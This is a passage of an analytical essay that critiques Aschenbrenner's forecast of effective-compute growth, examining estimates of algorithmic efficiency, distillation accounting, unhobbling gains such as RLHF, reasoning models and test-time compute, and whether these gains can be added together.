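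If the gains from data and recipe multiplied, changing both would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which is only about 15x over six years. They report that data and recipe contributed mostly separately to benchmark scores, but that doesn't guarantee that the compute savings multiply.

This is the best evidence for Millidge's view, although it too comes from small models. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Some improvements to the recipe also help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't show. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written material, so it may miss much of what developers have recently gained from data.

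Byrnes reaches a similar split from another example. A small open model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 8x better data, 5x better learning algorithms and 2.5x better use of the hardware. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But the total comes from comparing the two models' training costs, and without cheaper hardware it is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

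### Leaving out the teacher's compute

Distillation can make data look more valuable than it is. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small student model, so the compute that went into its larger teacher shows up as an efficiency gain.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If we ignore the small loss in capability, the apparent efficiency gain depends on how much of BERT's training compute we count.

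| What the count includes | Compute relative to BERT | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | 0.03 | 33x |
| The student and a tenth of the teacher (if ten students share it) | 0.13 | 7.7x |
| The student and the whole teacher | 1.03 | 0.97x |

If all of the teacher's compute is counted, the developer used slightly more compute than before and gained nothing in training efficiency. The 33x saving applies only to someone who already has access to the teacher.

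If the student comes out a year after its teacher, an analyst who tracks the least compute needed for each level of capability would record a 33x gain that year. The same error arises when a stronger model writes synthetic training text. But some studies that try to exclude such models still find very fast progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

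Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, so all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is clearly false and that it can bias the result because developers choose the size of a training run partly based on how good their methods are.

To simplify, he looks only at training data and ignores irreducible loss:

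ln(L) = constant − β·ln(D) − s·t − β·ε

L is the loss, D is the amount of training text, and β is how much adding text lowers the loss. The yearly decline in loss from better methods is s, and t is the time in years. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than usual for that year. The rate of efficiency progress is s/β, but the analyst can't observe ε and has to leave it out.

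If developers with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes the effect of those methods to the text, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. Both errors reverse if these developers use less text, perhaps because they can beat their competitors without it.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between developers' methods and the amount of text they used was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

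He compares two estimates of β to judge which case is more likely. Experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. If their β is too low by that factor of nine, correcting it would cut their estimated rate of progress from 0.43 OOM a year (2.7x) to about 0.05 OOM a year (1.1x).

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says that the two values could differ for many other reasons. For example, Ho and colleagues chose a version of the formula that leaves out irreducible loss, which lowers the fitted β and s by about the same proportion, so the ratio s/β could still be roughly right. A ninefold error is possible, but the comparison of exponents is weak evidence for it. The more general objection is much harder to dismiss, and it applies to almost every estimate that uses published models instead of controlled experiments.

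### Measuring the differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured some of the differences that Whitfill worries about. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They then fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

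where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

A tenfold increase in compute raises the left side by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%, so dividing any other effect by 0.79 converts it to OOMs of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.4x a year, close to the older estimates.

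Differences between developers were much larger. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times. Models from the same company also varied a great deal. After adjusting for the date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

The explanations overlap in Microsoft's figure. Microsoft's Phi models are small and learned partly from text written by stronger "teacher" models. The formula 6ND leaves out the compute used for those teachers, so some of the company's apparent skill comes from better data and uncounted compute. Mertens and colleagues include datasets and teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce", so it measures everything a company does differently, not just its algorithms.

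These differences also affect estimates that track the least compute needed for a fixed score. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on one benchmark, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or roughly 7x a year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or roughly 90x a year. The fastest rates come from comparing an ordinary early model with an exceptionally efficient later one, and much of the difference between them is unrelated to their dates.

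The study concludes that compute mattered far more than efficiency for the best-performing models. It credits compute with 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best late one. Compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two.

That growth figure is probably too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on its list. OpenAI has said it was aiming for a tenfold jump, which suggests a figure closer to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 240 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Using that figure in the same regression would reduce compute's contribution to the improvement by about a third. Compute would still be the largest factor, but efficiency would matter more than the study suggests.

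### Which explanations fit together

Scale-dependent methods and better data can both be responsible, because they affect different estimates. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of ordinary text, including Wikipedia. Training a model on exam-style questions would do little to improve its score on that text, but switching from LSTMs to Transformers would help a lot. Estimates from benchmark scores mostly cover recent years, when nearly every model was already a Transformer, and data aimed at the benchmarks could easily make the estimated rates of progress look faster. Better data might also make the scaling line steeper, in which case the two explanations would be hard to separate.

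Neither explanation justifies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are Transformers, so the largest scale-dependent gain, from adopting the Transformer, doesn't apply. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates include nearly 10x for better-balanced training, 2x for mixture of experts and 1.33x for the smaller changes. Adding the 12x for data that Patel and Han found gives about 320x, or 2.6x a year. These numbers come from different scales and leave out post-training and synthetic data, so the total could easily be several times larger, but it would have to be 3,000 times larger to reach a million. Efficiency may have grown 10x a year recently, but probably not over the whole period since 2019.

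Each explanation affects how an efficiency trend extends into the future. If much of the trend comes from scale-dependent methods, it depends more on compute than on time and would slow if compute growth slowed. A forecast that starts at GPT-4 already uses a Transformer as its reference, so the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs adds nothing to effective compute after that. A trend that goes back to 2012 includes this advantage, so it is probably too fast for such a forecast. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls scale dependence only weak evidence against drawing conclusions from past progress. That seems fair for progress in general, since developers may find more such methods, but applying the old rate to a count that starts at GPT-4 assumes they will.

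If better data is responsible, the trend depends on what developers pay for and which skills they choose to teach. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11x on difficult mathematics, compared with 7.5x on MMLU-Pro, and even larger differences between individual models. Efficiency may therefore improve much faster on tasks that developers can easily write questions for than on, say, a research project lasting several months.

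Because developers differ, it is unclear whose progress the trend describes. Efficiency can improve at very different rates for the average across all models, the most efficient small model and the next leading model. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the rate for the next leading model, which is determined mostly by methods that a few companies keep secret.

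## Unhobbling: putting numbers on post-training, tools and thinking time

Unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner leaves out of his sum, gets more out of a base model that already exists, often for a small fraction of the compute that went into pre-training. *Situational Awareness* lists six kinds:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer.
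- Chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- Scaffolding, a program that calls the model repeatedly, for example to make a plan, propose several solutions and criticise them.
- Tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.
- Longer context, meaning how much text the model can take in at once. This grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to over a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.
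- Other post-training improvements, which after GPT-4's release raised its score on the MATH problems from about 50% to 72%.

Some unhobbling methods change the model's parameters, some change only the software around it, and some use more computation for every answer. The resources they need therefore differ greatly, even when the gains look similar.

### Pricing a technique in training compute

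Researchers convert such gains into OOMs by estimating the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. The simplest way to estimate it is to find a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger model without it. For example, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better on some maths problems with chain of thought than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute (540/62). Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain at 9x or more.

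When the data allow it, they calculate a specific value instead of a lower bound. One of their examples involves a verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers usually trained verifiers by checking only whether the final answer was right. Having people check every step of the reasoning raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 8 percentage points. With the usual kind of verifier, a model with 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a rise of 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the calculation is:

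1. The 20 points took log₁₀(200), or 2.3 OOMs.
2. The 8 points are worth 8/20 of that, or 0.92 OOM.
3. As a factor, 0.92 OOM is about 8x.

This estimate is reasonable because 8 points is well inside the measured 20-point range. Outside that range, the straight line can give absurd results. An agent called LATS gained 39 points on a question-answering test where GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 15. Assuming GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400x, based on only two data points. For Minerva, Google's maths model, the formula gives a factor of 1.2 million on MATH, and Davidson and colleagues call some of the Minerva results implausibly high.

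### What the measurements found

Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced each technique. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5x, and Aschenbrenner summarises the typical range as 5x to 30x. The table shows some of the techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
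| Chain of thought | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| LATS agent | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26x on a maths test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Further training on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5x on science, over 67x on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

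These numbers are probably too high on average, because inventors tend to test a technique where it helps most. Google had also trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and chain of thought look more useful by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, they got much smaller gains.

The largest gain in the table belongs to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That difference in size corresponds to about 130x in compute, or 2.1 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues reach 3,900x by multiplying the gain from example answers (30x) by the gain from RLHF (130x).

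But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce answers that people prefer, which is also what the comparison measured. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A gain of over 100x therefore means that the small model was much easier to use, not that it knew as much as one trained with 100 times the compute.

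METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured something closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast (METR, 2024). It gave agents 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one and answering questions using a browser. With the same simple scaffolding, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

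Aschenbrenner describes the same results as a rise from 5% to 20% to nearly 40%, and gives 20% as the figure for GPT-4 as first released. His account suggests that post-training, tools and scaffolding all contributed to the later gains. In METR's results, however, OpenAI's post-training accounts for 25 of the 33 points, and the other 8 could be chance. Two publicly available scaffolding programs did worse than METR's simplest one.

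METR compares the gain from post-training to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues guess that those two models differ by a factor of ten in training compute, which would make OpenAI's post-training worth about 1 OOM on these tasks. The true value could be lower, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It could also be higher, because METR put more work into its GPT-4 agents than its GPT-3.5 agents, which may have exaggerated the difference between them.

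The next large gain came from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times as much as it actually used. Estimates for other models and for two maths benchmarks ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

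The estimate depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also attributes all improvement along the GPT curve to more compute, although OpenAI's pre-training methods were improving too. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. That gain required little extra training compute, probably less than 20% more than the ordinary models in the comparison used.

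### Why the gains don't fit one scale

The 1 OOM for GPT-4's post-training and the further 1 OOM for reasoning are hard to add to Aschenbrenner's total, mainly because neither figure holds across tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. For one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on a maths test as on GPQA Diamond. An OOM of unhobbling therefore usually improves performance on a narrower range of tasks than an OOM from a larger training run.

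Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply. Multiplying the minimum gains for tools (20x), chain of thought (9x) and a verifier (26x) gives about 4,700x, or 3.7 OOMs. That would match the growth in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which isn't believable for three fairly simple additions. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several techniques help with the same task, though few studies measure techniques both separately and together.

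In the AlphaCode paper, DeepMind added six techniques, one after another, to a billion-parameter version of its system for programming contests. The success rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%, so three of the six additions slightly lowered it. Together, the six techniques helped about as much as 6x more training compute, which is typical of a single technique in the survey.

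For some abilities, the gain can't be expressed as an amount of pre-training compute. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment to build an agent that could carry out chemical syntheses. A base model that only produces text can't do this, however much compute goes into its training. Davidson and colleagues left many agents out of their estimates for this reason. Even when the gain can be measured, a huge one may only mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test.

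This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's count, because the change from chatbot to agent is the unhobbling he cares about most. He claims that unhobbling is roughly as large as the gains from compute or efficiency. That is plausible for maths and coding, where single steps have been worth about 1 OOM, but nobody has a scale for checking the claim when it comes to the ability to do a job.

Turning the gains into a yearly rate is harder still. Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year would add 2.3 OOMs between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic gives no reasoning for the figure, and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Such a rate would help Anthropic apply its safety policy, which requires it to judge whether a model is unlikely to reach a dangerous level of ability unless post-training techniques advance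 surprisingly fast.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate a rate for a similar purpose and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how techniques combine. Using a rate also means assuming that developers will keep finding new techniques, and some existing ones look like one-time gains. For example, once a system generates many answers and submits the most common one, there may not be a much better way to choose.

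### Trading thinking time for training

Aschenbrenner's largest unhobbling estimate is for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. He treats each token as a word of internal monologue and assumes a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens the model can use well | Human working time | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | Starting point (ChatGPT in 2024) |
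| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

The table's times are about right if we take three of each unit. At 100 tokens a minute, three thousand tokens take half an hour and three million take 500 hours, or about three months of work. But the table compares only the amount of thinking. A person who spends three months on a project also learns from it and notices mistakes, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that the models of 2024 went "off the rails" or got stuck after a while. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task, a count that included everything they reread.

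*Situational Awareness* converts thinking time into training compute using a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. In that study, 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute improved play as much as 1 OOM of extra training compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs of test-time compute would equal 4/1.2, or about 3.3, OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 3 and compares it to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

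His condition, "if a similar relationship held", is a large assumption, because Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can look ahead through possible moves and learn from the results of finished games. Results from language models offer a partial check. In the table below, the rows for the first four techniques divide the OOMs of extra compute per answer by the OOMs of compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues report.

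| Technique | Extra test-time compute | Worth in training compute | OOMs of thinking per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, maths | 10x | About 9x | About 1 |
| AlphaCode, a million attempts instead of a thousand | 1,000x | Over 100x | At most 1.5 |
| Verifier, maths | 200x | Over 26x | At most 1.6 |
| LATS agent, coding | 80x | Over 10x | At most 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 10–20x | About 3x | 2–2.6 |
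| Hex | | | 1.2 |

For Claude, the calculation starts from the central estimate of 10x, or one OOM, for reasoning models. Epoch AI attributes about half of that OOM to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, so each is worth about 3x. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs, so matching one OOM of training would take 2 to 2.6 OOMs of thinking. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth 1.5 to 2 OOMs of training, not 3.

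The split is uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers. If we credit the whole 10x to the extra tokens, the rate is 1.3 to 1.8, close to the Hex result.

So the exchange rate in Hex was somewhat favourable, at least for increases of one or two OOMs on problems with checkable answers. The case for extending it to 4 OOMs is much weaker. AlphaCode covers the widest range in the table, 3 OOMs, but it does so by writing many separate programs and discarding those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. A months-long research project has no such tests for discarding bad attempts.

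Later results confirm that reasoning models were a major change, although they don't show how much effective compute the change was equivalent to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends for reasoning and other models on four measures. On three of them, which rely heavily on maths and programming, reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

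Longer thinking, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects. Reinforcement learning is also no longer a small addition to training compute, so it could be counted twice, as compute and as unhobbling. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* suggests that progress in reasoning models may slow once the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as overall training compute.

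### Paying again for every answer

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that gains from thinking time differ from gains from training because the user pays for them at every use. A developer pays for a larger training run once and can spread the cost over all the model's answers.

How much this matters depends on how heavily people use the model. Suppose a developer wants an improvement worth 1 OOM of training compute. It can train a new model with ten times the compute, which by Hoffmann's rule has 3.2 times as many parameters and takes 3.2 times as much compute to run. Or it can keep the old model and give it 16 times as much thinking time, based on the Hex rate. The table shows the total compute in each case, in units of the old model's training compute.

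| Compute for serving the old model over its lifetime | Total with a larger model | Total with longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 17 |
| 10 | 42 | 161 |

Longer thinking takes much less compute than extra training for a small number of hard problems, but much more for mass use. Aschenbrenner forecasts AI workers that could automate a large number of jobs, which would be mass use. Treating 4 OOMs of thinking as equivalent to 3 OOMs of training hides this difference in total compute.

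The expense may still be acceptable. On Aschenbrenner's scale, three million tokens are equivalent to three months of thought. They would cost $180 at GPT-4's original price of $60 per million output tokens. An agent also has to reread its notes and files. If it worked in 3,000 steps and reread 50,000 tokens each time, it would read 150 million tokens, adding $4,500 at the original input price. That is still far less than three months' salary. But Ord's objection is strongest where agents are unreliable, because an agent that needed 100 attempts to get one good result would cost about $470,000.

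If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling by 3.2x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a 16-fold cost increase would disappear in about two and a half years. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* also argues against the view that these models will overturn the economics of AI. It treats them as a continuation of earlier innovations, which generally didn't much change how developers divide compute between building models and serving customers.

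### From chatbot to agent

Aschenbrenner thought a chatbot would become a coworker once it could think for much longer, use a computer as a person does, and learn about a company as a new employee does. He expected these changes together to produce a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, and thought this might not need a base model much better than GPT-4.

He was right about thinking time. In 2024 he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their errors, and OpenAI released o1 a few months later. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking. On his scale, that is more than ten hours of thought and over 2 of his 4 OOMs.

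The change from chatbots to agents has also happened, most clearly in programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change and reports that the tasks AI can reliably complete alone have been getting longer at an increasing rate. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2021–2024. These figures come from a company that sells the agents, but they fit the broader acceleration in programming scores.

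More code doesn't mean the agents can replace the programmers. Kwa, of METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that the company's Mythos model made them four times as productive. Todd is sceptical of this estimate in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites an estimate of about 1.6x by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research.

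Any of these figures would be large for a new tool. But if Anthropic could run drop-in replacements for its engineers, we would expect output per person to grow by much more than 1.6x or even 4x, unless it lacked the computing power to run them or test their ideas. The simplest explanation is that people still do much of the work besides writing code, such as deciding what to build and checking the result.

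There is much less evidence about memory and onboarding. Aschenbrenner hoped that very long context would solve onboarding, since a model could read a company's documents and message history before starting work. He had some reason to, because Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar and a dictionary in its context. But he also noted that models had no good way to turn what they learn in context into lasting skills, as people do with practice. An agent that depends on context has to reread the material for each new job, which is another cost the user pays repeatedly.

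The benchmark gains and the amount of merged code don't show whether an agent becomes more useful after a month in the same job, or whether it can finish a project lasting weeks without supervision. Benchmarks consist mostly of self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI notes that reasoning models do best on such tasks. By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast of agents had come true for a good deal of programming, but the remote worker he forecast did not yet exist, with a little over a year left.

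## Whether the parts can be added: overlap, dependence and error

Adding OOMs gives a sound forecast only if each gain is counted in just one term, no term's growth depends on another's, and all the terms measure progress towards the same capability. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their OOMs, but that doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

### Counting each gain once

Reinforcement learning can be counted under all three headings. It uses FLOP, which Epoch AI includes in its totals for physical compute. It also looks like an efficiency gain, since Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models perform as well as ordinary models with about ten times as much pre-training compute. *Situational Awareness* treats it as unhobbling, both as RLHF and as a way to teach models to plan and correct errors. The essay also mentions it as a way to keep improving base models when internet text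 runs out, which would make it part of effective compute.

The overlap mattered little when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, because pre-training then took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory pre-trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses another 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning. With the older method, it would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to get an equally good model. Reinforcement learning has therefore raised effective compute tenfold, or by 1 OOM.

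| How the analyst counts | Physical compute | Efficiency | Unhobbling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain once | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Efficiency relative to pre-training compute only | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| The same, with reasoning also counted as unhobbling | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

In the first row, physical compute includes all the FLOP used to train the finished model, which is 2 × 10²⁶. Efficiency is the compute the older method would have needed divided by that total, so it is 5x rather than 10x. Unhobbling covers only what happens after training, such as tools, scaffolding and longer thinking. To keep the benefit of longer thinking out of the efficiency term, the analyst has to compare models that use the same number of tokens per answer.

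This rule moves RLHF and other post-training out of Aschenbrenner's unhobbling category, for both GPT-4 and later models. He draws the boundary at the base model, which would also work if the physical compute term left out reinforcement learning. But his boundary is harder to use because outsiders usually see only the finished model.

Lower-precision arithmetic causes a similar problem. A chip can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and *Situational Awareness* counts this as a hardware gain. Training a good model with less precise numbers also takes better software, so the gain could count as algorithmic progress instead. If the chips and training time stay the same, the switch doubles the FLOP count and adds 0.3 OOM to physical compute. Adding another 0.3 OOM for the software would count the gain twice. This mistake is easy to make when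 efficiency estimates are based on prices or training costs, because cheaper operations lower those too.

The solution is to count operations under physical compute, whatever their precision, and to measure efficiency per operation. If lower precision makes the model slightly worse, efficiency falls. The same rule applies to FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention in a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so its benefit belongs under physical compute, because it makes better use of the chips.

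Efficiency estimates based on benchmarks, such as those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, already include some of the gains from post-training. Epoch AI notes that the older estimate of about 3x a year, based on language-model loss, does not include them. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and some scores also depend on longer thinking.

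A forecaster can therefore combine a pre-training estimate with a separate post-training term, or use a broader estimate alone. Ho's guess of 10x a year is a broader estimate that already covers post-training gains. Multiplying it by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training would count those gains twice, adding 1.9 OOMs over four years.

### When one term depends on another

The formula E = A × C describes existing models correctly even if efficiency, A, depends on physical compute, C. Any such dependence becomes a problem when a forecaster extends the trends in A and C separately and then asks what would happen if one of them changed.

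Suppose physical compute grows 0.6 OOM a year and measured efficiency grows 0.5, for a total of 1.1. In an additive model, halving compute growth to 0.3 leaves efficiency growth at 0.5, and the total falls to 0.8. But suppose four-fifths of the efficiency gain, or 0.4 OOM a year, comes from methods that help more as training runs get larger. That part of the gain also halves, to 0.2, while the remaining 0.1 is unchanged. The total is then 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.6 OOM a year.

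| Growth in physical compute (OOMs a year) | Total if efficiency is independent | Total if four-fifths of efficiency growth depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two models agree as long as compute grows at 0.6 OOM a year, so we can't tell from years of steady growth which one is right. But over four years at half that rate, the additive model gives 3.2 OOMs of effective compute and the dependent one gives 2.4, a sixfold difference.

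Four-fifths is only an illustration. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an even larger share of past gains to scale-dependent methods, but most of that share came from adopting the Transformer, which GPT-4 already used. *Situational Awareness* itself includes a scale-dependent gain. According to a footnote, the better balance between model size and training text reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 at GPT-3's scale and by more in larger runs.

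Efficiency can also depend on compute because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and small experiments can't identify ideas that fail only at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this into a model. In slightly different notation, they assume

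growth rate of A = constant × X^λ / A^β

where X is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ is how much additional experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If X^λ grows faster than A^β, the growth rate of A rises until the two are growing equally fast. If it grows more slowly, the rate falls. Either way, A ends up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of X.

Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate eventually lowers the example's total from 1.1 to 0.55 OOM a year, even if every method works equally well at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the adjustment to take only months at current growth rates.

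Their main model leaves out researchers' labour, so automated researchers in that model cannot speed up progress without more compute. In a variant that includes labour, efficiency growth depends on a weighted average of growth in experimental compute and growth in labour. If labour provided half of the 0.5 OOM and kept growing as before, efficiency would grow by 0.375 OOM a year after the slowdown, and the total would be about 0.68 OOM a year.

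Some evidence suggests that recent methods don't depend much on scale. Whitfill and colleagues compared the time horizons of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In both families, the horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate. If one family's methods had a growing advantage as compute increased, its horizon should have risen faster. But two families are a small sample, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the comparison doesn't test whether new ideas require more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

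Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that gains can also depend on each other within a single term. The optimiser Adam, for example, makes Transformers more efficient, but many of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. For the whole change from an LSTM to a small modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but the measured difference was 7.9x. In OOMs, the separate gains add up to 1.34, while the measured total is 0.90.

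Unhobbling depends on the base model in a similar way. Ho thinks RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A forecast that reduces growth in physical compute but leaves the gains from efficiency and unhobbling unchanged may therefore overestimate both.

### How errors combine

Aschenbrenner gets his total of 3 to 6 OOMs by adding the ends of his ranges for physical compute (2 to 3) and efficiency (1 to 3). This treats the errors as shared, so if compute is at the bottom of its range, efficiency is too.

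If the errors are independent, a low result for one term will often come with a high result for the other. The midpoints still add, to 4.5 OOMs, but the combined half-width is

h = √(h₁² + h₂² + 2r·h₁·h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the half-widths of the two ranges, here 0.5 and 1, and r is the correlation between the errors. The formula assumes that both ranges express the same level of confidence and are roughly symmetrical.

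| Relation between the errors | Half-width | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 1.12 | 3.4–5.6 OOMs |
| Partly shared (r = 0.5) | 1.32 | 3.2–5.8 OOMs |
| Fully shared (r = 1) | 1.50 | 3–6 OOMs |

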